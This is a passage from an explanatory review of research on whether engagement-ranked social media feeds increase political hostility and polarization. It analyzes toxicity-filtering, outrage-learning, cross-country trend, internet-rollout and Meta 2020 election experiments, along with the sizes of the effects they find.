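The first figure is a 67 percent increase in the number of shares, though Rathje and colleagues call it an increase in the "odds" of a share. Their model predicts the logarithm of a post's total shares, not whether a given reader will share it. If a post that doesn't mention the other side typically gets 100 shares, the model predicts 167 for a similar post with one word that does and 279 for one with two. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 67 percent increase in the odds would instead raise a reader's chance of sharing a post from, for example, 50 percent to 62.5 percent.

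The effect was larger for members of Congress (99 percent) than for news outlets (41 percent). Labels such as "leftist" had an even larger effect on their own, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on Donald Trump's name.

The word count measures how often posts mention the other side, not how hostile they are. For example, one of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet just announced that Trump had been impeached. Reactions give some indication of tone, since each additional word about the other side was associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook. Such posts also attracted comments, which Facebook's 2018 formula weighted heavily.

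Both platforms were also ranking these posts, so some of the 67 percent may be a result of ranking. If a feed shows one post to 10,000 people and another to 20,000, and 1 percent of readers share each, the second gets twice as many shares even though it is no more appealing. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the algorithms contributed.

The advantage of hostile posts also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examined partisan accounts in July 2024, around the attempt to assassinate Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement in both parties, but solidarity with one's own side became much more predictive right after these events.

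### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether hostility keeps people on a platform. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. After two weeks, the extension began a six-week period of hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It used a program that estimates what fraction of people would call a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive someone out of a discussion, and hid anything that scored above 0.3.

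The extension hid 7 percent of posts, comments and replies, which cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. The table compares the behavior of people with filtered feeds to that of people who saw everything.

| Outcome | Daily change | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook | −1.3 minutes | −9.2% |
| Ads seen on Facebook | −2.3 | −27% |
| Ads seen on Twitter | −0.5 | −6% |
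| Time on 38 related websites | +1.8 minutes | +22% |
| Toxicity of the user's own Facebook posts and comments | n/a | −30% |
| Toxicity of the user's own Twitter posts and comments | n/a | −25% |

An index combining nine kinds of engagement on the three platforms fell by only 0.054 standard deviations. Facebook contributed most to the drop, followed by Twitter and then YouTube.

People might spend less time reading simply because the extension left them less to read, whatever it hid. On Facebook, time spent fell 9.2 percent, not much more than the 7 percent of content removed, although the 7 percent is an average over all three platforms. The 27 percent drop in ads is harder to explain that way. The experiment had no group that lost the same number of harmless posts, so we can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effect of a shorter feed.

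Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which some saw more toxic posts than others but all feeds were the same length. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 percent, even though this earned them nothing extra. This supports the idea that toxicity itself attracts people, probably by making them curious.

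People enjoy some "toxic" posts but can be drawn in by others they would rather not see. Participants found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and there was weak evidence that they wanted more money to read others like it. But they found a profane post more entertaining than a milder version.

A companion paper, *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (2024), analyzes a platform's incentives. A platform funded by advertising can profit from showing people content that harms them if it also keeps them there longer. Charging a subscription instead removes this incentive, because harmful content lowers what people will pay. The exception is when people also stay because others use the platform. Competition also increases what a platform loses by showing less harmful content. People whose feeds became milder spent more time on other sites, mainly social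 media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

The size of the effect still matters for Russell's argument. Toxic posts increase engagement, so ranking by engagement can favor them. But they were a small part of what these people saw, and hiding most of them reduced activity on the platforms only modestly. The feeds did not adapt either. The posts that the platforms sent to the two groups, measured before the extension removed any, were equally toxic on average, even after one group had stopped seeing and answering such posts on their computers. Six weeks may be too short to detect a response, and the platforms were still receiving ordinary data from the participants' phones.

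### What likes teach posters

The drop in the toxicity of people's own posts is evidence that what they read affects what they write, but they didn't necessarily become milder people. Someone who sees fewer insults has fewer to answer, and might be as rude as before once the extension is removed. In Kalra's experiment in India, people who saw fewer toxic posts became more likely to share the ones they did see, which suggests their tastes hadn't changed much.

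Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, asked whether the response to a post changes what its author writes later. In two observational studies, they followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets, using a program trained to identify moral outrage. People who got more likes and retweets for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterward. They also expressed more outrage when it was common in their networks. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, people responded less to likes and retweets.

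The observational studies can't rule out that something else caused both changes. During a week-long scandal, for example, readers may reward outrage more each day while posters find more in the news to be outraged about. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, on a simulated Twitter where they controlled the feedback. Participants learned to choose outraged posts more often when those posts got more likes and shares. The feedback caused this change, but the participants were picking posts in a short exercise, without real followers or a reputation to lose.

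Together these studies come closest to showing that engagement signals change users. Here the people who post learn by reinforcement, and a platform's software can contribute to this without learning anything about how to influence them. The studies show a change in how people express themselves, and someone can write angrier posts without adopting more extreme policy views or coming to dislike the other party more.

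It is also unclear how much of this learning is due to ranking. Other users' likes would reward outrage on a chronological feed too, but ranking can make the reward larger. Suppose 3 percent of readers like an author's outraged posts and 2 percent like her calm ones. If a chronological feed shows each post to 1,000 people, the outraged post gets 30 likes and the calm one gets 20. If a ranked feed shows the outraged post to 2,000 people and the calm one to 500, they get 60 and 10. With no change in readers' tastes, outrage now earns six times as many likes as calm, up from one and a half times.

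*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* separated the two influences in four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favored the reader's own side. Readers then overestimated how common such posts were, and partly for that reason intended to write more of them. A "bridging" algorithm reduced the number of these posts, but people then underestimated how common some of them were. The experiments show that ranking can change what people think is normal even when they receive no likes. But they measured intentions rather than posts, so they don't establish how much ranking has changed what people write on X or Facebook.

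### Ranking and the supply of posts

David Clementson, a communication researcher at the University of Georgia, argues that this kind of learning may be among the most important effects of ranking. His commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) describes engagement-based ranking as a selection environment that rewards some messages and shows posters what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to read. Clementson thinks this explains how experiments can find small or mixed effects on people's beliefs even if ranking seriously damages public information.

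An experiment that moves some people to a chronological feed will miss this effect because both groups still read posts from the same pool. Suppose that years of ranking have raised the hostile share of political posts on a platform from 20 to 35 percent. The chronological feed shows that 35 percent, while the ranked feed shows 45 percent because the algorithm favors hostile posts. The experiment finds the 10-point difference between the feeds but misses the 15-point rise that affected both, so it understates the total effect of 25 points.

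The same problem affects audits. In Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter, 52 percent of the political tweets in people's chronological feeds expressed anger. The algorithm hadn't selected those tweets for those readers, but if Clementson is right, some of the people who wrote them may have learned to write that way because ranking had rewarded it for years.

The argument is plausible, and the studies of posters support parts of it, but nobody has yet measured the effect on a whole platform. A rise in angry posts isn't enough to show it, because American politics became more hostile for other reasons during the same years. The leaked complaints from European parties about Facebook's 2018 formula describe this effect, but they are self-reports. A better test would follow the same accounts before and after a sudden change in ranking. If X really cut the reach of ragebait in mid-2026, authors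 who had depended on angry replies should have changed their tone more than those who hadn't, and more on X than elsewhere. Ideally, a platform would randomize whole communities that mostly read one another, such as towns or small countries, so that both authors and readers experienced the new ranking. Researchers would also have to count accounts that quit or lose their audience, since posts overall can become more hostile even if no individual author changes.

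Even a large effect on the supply of hostile posts wouldn't show that users' opinions had become more extreme. Hostile posts can change opinions only if people see them, and experiments that alter what people see test whether exposure has that effect. In Kalra's study, a month with 27 percent fewer toxic posts made no detectable difference to political attitudes. The supply-side argument can therefore explain a change in beliefs only if there is evidence that years of exposure have an effect that a month doesn't, or that hostility affects people differently when everyone is exposed to it at once.

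## Population trends in polarization and social media use

Russell blames feeds for political upheaval on the scale of a resurgence of fascism. National surveys can test a claim that large, at least roughly, while studies of individual posts can't. If feeds caused the upheaval, polarization should have risen after people began using them, and risen more among heavy users than among people who rarely went online.

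### When American polarization rose

Affective polarization in the United States was already rising before social media existed, so feeds can't have started the rise. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) calculates that in 1978 the average partisan rated members of her own party 27.4 points above members of the other party on a 0-to-100 scale. By 2020 the gap was 56.3 points. It grew by about 2.8 points per decade before 2000 and 9.3 afterward, so feeds may have sped up the rise.

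Americans' policy views may have become more polarized after 2008. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) used 14 questions from American election surveys between 1988 and 2024. An algorithm split each year's respondents into two groups with similar answers, ignoring party. Comparing Democrats with Republicans can mislead because the gap between them grows when people switch to the party that already suits them, even if nobody's views change. The distance between the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly changed from 1988 to 2008, rose until 2020, and then fell slightly. Over the whole period, it increased from 0.22 to 0.36.

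The rise in polarization began around 2008, which coincided with the spread of social media but also with the financial crisis and the election of Barack Obama, and five of the 14 questions were about the position of Black Americans. The left-leaning group moved by about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.01 for the right-leaning group. That is hard to connect with a resurgence of fascism, although a small far-right movement might not show up in average policy views.

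Studies disagree about whether polarization was already rising before 2008. *Public Ideological Polarization* (Pattison, 2025) uses a measure that is highest when people hold opposite extreme views and their opinions on different issues go together. By that measure, Americans have been polarizing for three decades, mostly because they disagree more in general. If this is right, the timing gives less support to the idea that social media is the cause.

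### Old and young Americans

*Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) compares trends in polarization across age groups. In 2012, about 80 percent of Americans aged 18 to 39 used social media, compared with less than 20 percent of those aged 75 and older. The paper's polarization index combines nine measures, including feelings about the parties, voting for the same party in different races, and holding consistently liberal or conservative views. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 in the oldest group and 0.05 in the youngest.

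As a rough calculation, suppose social media changed every user's polarization by the same amount, and all other causes changed everyone's by the same amount. If 80 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old used social media, these numbers would imply that other causes added 0.49 to everyone's polarization and social media subtracted 0.55 from each user's. It is more likely that the other causes affected old people more strongly. In that case, something other than using social media produced most of the rise.

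The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), reached a similar conclusion. In a brief for the Cato Institute (2017), the economists report that polarization grew twice as much over 20 years among people aged 65 and older as among those under 40. In 2016, the older group was about a third as likely as the younger group to use social media.

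The age comparison is weaker evidence about the internet in general, because access grew by similar amounts across age groups until 2008 and then grew faster among the old. If the internet polarized people, we would therefore not expect the young to have changed more than the old.

*A note on internet use and the 2016 U.S. presidential election outcome*, by the same economists, examines Donald Trump's election. Relative to the trend for earlier Republican candidates, Trump if anything did better among the groups least active online. The internet may still have helped him among its users, but his victory didn't depend on an unusual swing among them.

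### Twelve countries

Boxell and colleagues' international comparison uses 149 surveys from 12 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Each country's first survey dates from between 1967 and 1993. The table gives the average change in affective polarization, in points per decade.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
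| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarization rose in six countries and fell in six. Social media became popular in all twelve, so it evidently doesn't produce a large rise everywhere. In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro concluded that universal causes fit the pattern less well than causes more distinctive to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news. The published paper's abstract omits that conclusion.

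The last two columns of the table give more support to a common cause. In 11 of the 12 countries, all but Switzerland, the trend was higher after 2000 than before, as would be expected from a shared cause. Feeds could have raised polarization even in Germany if something else lowered it by more. But every country except Germany has only three to seven surveys after 2000, and the change in trend was statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. Facebook also launched after 2000, so any shared cause could be the internet as a whole or something unrelated to it.

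Some estimates are also fragile. Counting only the two largest parties changes Japan's trend for the whole period from −0.3 to +23 points per decade, based on three surveys.

Boxell and colleagues also checked which other trends accompanied polarization. Countries where online news spread faster did not polarize faster. The clearest link was with polarization among politicians, though voters may be influencing politicians rather than the reverse. Both results are uncertain because the study covered only 12 countries.

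Young and colleagues used surveys from 76 countries between 1999 and 2022 to look for a worldwide trend in policy views. The distance between each country's two opinion groups grew by less than 0.02 on average over the period. Disagreement within the groups also grew, so the researchers saw no clear sign of a global rise in polarization.

### Where the internet arrived first

People who choose to get fast internet differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups proves little about its effects. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places that got fast internet at different times for reasons unrelated to politics.

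*The Hostile Audience* (Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar, 2017) used differences in state right-of-way laws, which affect what it costs a company to lay cable under public land, to estimate how broadband changes people's feelings about the two parties. The method, called instrumental variables, divides one difference by another. Suppose, as an invented example, that in states with permissive laws the share of homes with broadband is 10 percentage points higher, and the average gap between people's feelings about the two parties is 0.2 points wider. If the laws affect those feelings *only* through broadband, the extra tenth of homes must account for the whole 0.2 points, so broadband widens the gap in those homes by an average of 2 points (0.2 divided by 0.1).

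That condition would fail if permissive states were already more partisan. Lelkes and colleagues found no link between the laws and a state's ideology, income, education or governor's party, or its partisan hostility in 2000.

The study used surveys from 2004 and 2008 and measured hostility by how much better people rated their own party's presidential candidate than the other party's. If every state had had the most permissive laws, average hostility would have risen from 0.65 to about 0.67, which is equivalent to a gap of about 34 points instead of 30 between the two candidates' ratings on a 0-to-100 scale.

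Their model also implies that the growth of broadband between 2000 and 2008 widened the gap between Americans' feelings about the parties by about 6 points. At its average rate of growth since 2000, the gap would have widened by about 7 points in those years, so broadband would explain most of the rise. This estimate conflicts with the evidence on age and is probably too high. When the researchers based their estimates on terrain, which also affects the cost of laying cable, the results were about half to two-thirds as large. The method also measures the effect only on people who went online because access became cheaper, and others may have reacted less.

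The effect appeared in 2004 as well as 2008. Facebook had no news feed until 2006, so something else must have polarized people in 2004. Lelkes and colleagues suspect partisan news sites, which broadband users visited about twice as much as dial-up users did.

Melnikov (2023), in *Mobile Internet and Political Polarization*, used polls of nearly 1.8 million Americans from 2008 to 2017, a period when many more people had social media feeds. During those years, 3G networks, the first that let people actively browse the web on their phones, spread across the country. He compared changes in political views in ZIP codes that gained 3G with changes over the same years in ZIP codes whose coverage stayed the same. After 3G arrived, Democrats became more liberal and Republicans more conservative. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts, had no such effect. Melnikov got similar results from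 places where frequent lightning had delayed 3G construction.

Smartphones drove much of the growth in social media, so this is the strongest rollout evidence for Russell's side. But 3G also gave people access to the rest of the internet. Melnikov found that after 3G arrived, Republicans visited more misinformation sites, while Democrats read slightly more traditional news. Either change could have changed people's views without a ranked feed.

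Outside the United States, mobile internet has also turned people against their governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2020) used surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries and found that approval of the government fell as 3G spread, but only where the internet was uncensored. Melnikov cites several studies that link internet access to the rise of populist parties in Europe. This is the closest these studies come to the political upheaval Russell describes. However, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G helped expose real corruption. People who turn against a government after learning that it is corrupt have gained information, and Freitas-Groff would not count that as a change in what they want.

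### What nearly 500 studies found

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles on digital media and politics. It reports 354 associations for the ten most studied outcomes and classifies most as good or bad for democracy. People who used digital media more tended to participate more in politics, know more about it and see more varied news. But they also tended to trust institutions less, and most studies linked digital media to more polarization, populism and hate.

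Only 24 of the articles used methods that could show cause and effect. Their results mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was an experiment in which two months of news from politically opposed outlets on Facebook reduced affective polarization.

Most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harms appeared mainly in Europe and the United States, and partly in Russia. Some of this difference may reflect a shortage of studies in authoritarian countries. Within Russia, social media increased xenophobic violence only in areas where nationalist feeling was already strong.

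The review counts the direction of each result but not its size, so a study in which polarization rose by a tenth of a point counts as much as one in which it rose by ten points. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations, and studies that found no association may have gone unpublished. The review's "digital media" category covers everything from broadband to Twitter, so the totals can't show how much ranking algorithms contributed.

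### Indirect effects and poor stand-ins

Feeds can affect older people who never use them. Polarized young people may influence their parents, or politicians and television channels may become more extreme to please an audience that feeds have polarized. Boxell and colleagues acknowledged this in 2017 but wrote in the Cato brief that such effects would need to be "quite large, relative to the direct effect" for the internet to be the main cause of rising polarization.

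If the indirect effect reached everyone equally, young people should still have polarized more than older people, because they would also experience the direct effect of their own feeds. To explain why they didn't, the indirect effect would have to be much stronger among the old, perhaps because they watch more television news. It could also work in the opposite direction. Melnikov found that after 3G arrived, people in Republican ZIP codes became more liberal if misinformation sites were popular in the rest of their county, possibly as a backlash.

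Russell's explanation is that feeds change the people who use them. The index for young adults, the heaviest users, rose by only 0.05 in 16 years, so unless something else was making them less polarized, the direct effect of feeds was small. Feeds could still have done great damage to a country's politics, for example by rewarding hostile posts, if their indirect effects on older adults were large enough, but that would not support Russell's explanation.

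Internet access is also a poor stand-in for ranked feeds. Someone with broadband may use it mainly for email, and Twitter's feed was entirely chronological until 2016, the last year of the age data. This seriously weakens the finding that polarization didn't rise faster where online news spread faster. It equally weakens the positive results of Lelkes and colleagues and of Melnikov, because the effects they found may have come from partisan websites. The age comparison holds up better because it includes social media use, which differed widely between old and young.

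None of these studies compares people who used the same platform with and without ranking. Twitter's chronological control group would have allowed that comparison, but the company's published study did not include a survey of the group's opinions.

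## The 2020 US election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

A platform can separate the effects of ranked feeds from those of the rest of the internet by changing some people's feeds and leaving other people's alone, which national surveys can't do. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to run such experiments around the US presidential election of November 2020. Its researchers and outside academics changed the feeds of thousands of consenting adults for three months, and paid thousands of others to stay off the platforms.

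### Who designed it and who paid

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side of the U.S. 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study and chose 15 other researchers to join them. Meta paid for the research. The academics took no payment for their work, though several had financial ties to the company, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

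The team registered its analysis plans before any data were available, so nobody could choose the outcomes after seeing the results. The lead academics had the final say over those plans and the text of the papers, and Meta had no right to block publication. Participants gave informed consent. But Meta kept control of the data. According to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another of the project's papers, Meta wrote the code that prepared the raw platform data, and the academics reviewed and approved it.

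The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent more than 500 hours watching the researchers work. In an interview published as *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other projects should copy it. The academics never had the raw data on individual users, and Meta would not let them invent new kinds of feed to test. Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were probably the papers least likely to find large effects. He offered an innocent explanation for this order, that experiments are quicker to analyze.

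These limits give more reason to question which questions the project asked than whether its answers are correct. For example, Meta could have tested whether a fixed model predicted people with ranked feeds more accurately than people with chronological ones. None of the project's papers described here did this, so they test only the part of Russell's claim about extremity.

### Three changes to the feed

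Each feed experiment lasted three months, and its control group kept the usual ranking. Meta recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds. About 1.3 percent of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw an invitation agreed to take part, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They were unusually keen users, so the researchers weighted the survey results to represent Facebook's users as a whole.

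In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a randomly chosen group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They spent much less time on the platforms, and liked, commented and reshared less. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half.

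Facebook's ranking showed users more uncivil content than a chronological feed did, but less content from untrustworthy sources. The increase in incivility is consistent with what Milli and colleagues later found on Twitter. Untrustworthy sources appeared less often because Facebook demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and a chronological feed has no such penalty. The experiment therefore compared chronological order with a mixture of engagement predictions and penalties, so it can't show what a feed ranked by engagement alone would have done.

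Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. But reading more political news could have hardened people's views about as much as reading fewer insults softened them, so a null result for the whole feed doesn't show that each kind of content in it is harmless.

A second experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed everything that friends, groups and pages had reshared. People then saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked less on partisan news. Iyer reports that the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average American user, while the group without reshares spent 64 percent more, which is only about 5 percent less time than the control group. People without reshares also knew less about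 recent news, but their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber theory with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that it predicted shared the user's politics. The demotion covered non-political posts too, because the median American user's feed was only 6.9 percent political content and 6.7 percent news.

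The table shows where posts came from in the control group and in each experiment. "Other side" means sources with the opposite political leaning, and the last column is the remainder.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Other side | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% |

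Demotion cut the share of like-minded content by about a third, from 143 of the 267 posts seen on an average day to 92 of 255. It also slightly reduced uncivil content, from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly.

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people after the election, while their feeds were still altered. They measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, and found no significant effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates, including those two, were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The largest estimate, 0.056, was for how consistently people's votes and opinions of candidates followed their ideology, and was toward slightly more partisanship among people who saw fewer like-minded posts. They also looked for effects in groups such as people who were already ideologically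 extreme or who had seen the most like-minded content. None of their 272 planned estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

People with altered feeds interacted less with like-minded sources overall because they saw fewer posts from them, but they were more likely to interact with each post they did see. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that changing the algorithm can't fully counteract people's taste for congenial content. Selection may partly explain the result, since the like-minded posts that still appeared despite heavy demotion were presumably the ones Facebook expected people to like most.

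### Separate audiences for news

Another paper from the project, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, described what people saw without changing it. It covered 208 million American users and about 640,000 links to political news between September 2020 and February 2021.

The researchers used a segregation index, which compares the audiences of the news that conservatives and liberals see. The index is 0 if both groups see the same news and 1 if they see entirely different news. If the average conservative sees stories whose audience is 70 percent conservative, and the average liberal sees stories whose audience is 35 percent conservative, the index is the difference, 0.35. The researchers found about this level when they compared news websites.

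They calculated the segregation index for the people who could have seen a story, those who did see it and those who interacted with it. Segregation rose at each step. The first increase reflects the feed's selection and the second reflects people's choices, although the two are hard to separate because the feed's selection depends partly on their earlier choices. Stories from pages and groups had more segregated audiences than stories from friends. Many more sites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and most of the misinformation had conservative audiences.

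These results and the experiments led to a public argument over whether Meta's platforms divide people. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as saying the experiments added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful affective polarization. Stroud replied that this was "not the statement we would make". Meagan Phelan of *Science*, which published three of the first four papers, told Meta that the findings suggested its algorithms were an important part of what keeps people divided.

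Phelan's statement is fair if "divided" means reading different news, which González-Bailón and colleagues measured. The evidence does not support it if "divided" means disliking one another, because Nyhan and colleagues reduced a closely related kind of separation and found no change in those feelings. Only about 4 percent of what people saw on Facebook was political news with a link, which may help explain how both results can be true.

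### Leaving the platform altogether

Deactivation experiments remove a person's whole account, including the ranking, friends, groups and advertising. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow studied 2,897 Facebook users and paid some of them to leave the site for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left became less polarized on an overall index, mainly because their views on policy moved closer together.

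The 2020 project repeated the experiment with much larger samples. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest, who formed the control group, got $25 to stay off for one week, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Some people broke the agreement, but daily use fell by about 83 percent relative to the control group.

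The table gives the estimated effect of leaving, in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals where available. Negative numbers mean less polarization.

| Experiment | Affective polarization | Issue polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | −0.06, not significant | −0.10, significant |
| Facebook, 2020 | −0.031 (−0.062 to −0.000) | Not significant; interval within ±0.04 |
| Instagram, 2020 | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) | Not significant; interval within ±0.04 |

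The Facebook estimate for affective polarization in 2020 is barely significant on its own, and not significant after the planned correction for testing several outcomes. The results for issue polarization differ between the two years. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people saw politics everywhere during the 2020 presidential campaign, so leaving Facebook made less difference. The surveys also asked about different issues.

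The surveys did detect other effects of leaving Facebook in 2020. People who left took part in politics less, mostly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online. They also knew less about recent news, by 0.098 standard deviations. Leaving had reduced news knowledge by a similar amount in 2018, and *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* also found a loss in a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election.

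This makes the one significant result for polarization harder to interpret. People who hear less about current disputes may be less sure of their party's position, and so may disagree less with the other party. That would be a change in what they knew rather than in what they wanted, a distinction Freitas-Groff drew in arguing against Russell.

Deactivation removes everything on Facebook along with the ranking, so its effect is an upper limit on the effect of ranking only if the rest of Facebook doesn't make people milder. If, for example, ranking raised affective polarization by 0.10 standard deviations and contact with friends and relatives lowered it by 0.07, leaving would reduce it by only 0.03, about what Allcott and colleagues found. People who deactivated also moved to other feeds. The Facebook control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the app, and people who left put about 10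 of those minutes into Instagram and other social apps. The Instagram control group spent only 16 minutes a day on the app, and people who left put about half of that time into other social apps.

### What size of effect the nulls rule out

A result that isn't statistically significant means little unless we know how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of their eight measures. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th, while a change of 0.03 standard deviations would move them to about the 51st.

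Allcott and colleagues offer another yardstick. They cite Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimate that American affective polarization has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. In the same economists' figures, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties grew by 5.6 points per decade, so one standard deviation is about 27 points. The conversion is rough because the experiments used their own indexes, but it gives a sense of scale:

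- The limit of 0.12 in the like-minded experiment equals about 3 points, or nearly six years of average growth.
- The Facebook deactivation estimate of 0.031 equals a little under 1 point, or a year and a half of growth.
- The outer end of that estimate's interval, 0.062, equals about 1.7 points, or three years of growth.

These effects on each person are small, and they are evidence against any theory that a few months of ranking visibly transforms the average user. Russell spoke of hundreds of small nudges a day that turn people into "somebody else". If such nudges were affecting most people in late 2020, and stopped when Facebook changed the feed or people left, some difference should have appeared.

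But the limits are large compared with the growth of polarization over the same few months. Since 2000 the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has grown by about 9.3 points per decade, or 0.23 points every three months. If ranked feeds caused *all* of this growth, and switching to a chronological feed stopped it without undoing past growth, the two groups would differ after three months by 0.23 points, or less than 0.01 standard deviations, which is too small for any of these experiments to have detected.

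The experiments could have detected a large effect that wears off quickly. Suppose that Facebook had added 9 points to the average user's gap since 2000, and that a fifth of this faded during five weeks away. The people who left would then have ended up 1.8 points less polarized, just outside the interval that Allcott and colleagues found. The experiments are therefore much better evidence against strong, reversible effects than against slow, lasting ones.

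They also measured averages and, like Kalra's survey in India, were too small to detect rare cases of radicalization.

### Time, habits and networks

Three months is short compared with the decade or more that many participants had already spent on Facebook. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture cumulative effects over years, and call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users. They found no evidence that the results differed by age or by how long people had been on Facebook. This eases the concern a little, because we might expect a change of feed to affect newer users more if their attitudes were still forming. However, by 2020 even fairly new members might have used other ranked feeds for years.

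Habits and followed accounts also outlast a change in ranking. A chronological feed still shows the friends, pages and groups that a person added under the old system, some of which Facebook had suggested. The same is true of the other two feed experiments. If ranking causes harm by changing whom people follow, changing the order of posts later won't undo it, and later work on X suggests that switching a ranked feed on has a different effect from switching it off. Deactivation partly answers this objection, because it removes the followed accounts along with the ranking. People who left Facebook in 2020 became only slightly less polarized, if at all. But any lasting effect that ranking had already had on their opinions or loyalties would remain after they left.

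Nyhan and colleagues raise a related difficulty with their experiment. For ethical reasons, they reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources rather than increasing it. Finding no effect from a reduction doesn't rule out an effect from an increase. People who already know their side's arguments may be little affected by hearing them less often, while a newcomer who suddenly hears nothing else might change a good deal.

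A harder objection to answer with these data is that the researchers changed the feeds of individuals scattered across the country, while almost everyone those people knew kept the usual ranking. If ranking changes what people post, as Clementson argues, or how news channels and politicians behave, it affected both the people whose feeds were changed and the comparison group, so comparing them doesn't measure that effect.

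Allcott and colleagues also list this as a limit of deactivation. They write that if many people left at once, or Facebook disappeared, people might get their information differently and news outlets might cover different things. But this objection is not a defense of Russell's mechanism, which acts on individual readers, because these experiments were designed to find effects on individuals.

### Meta's emergency measures

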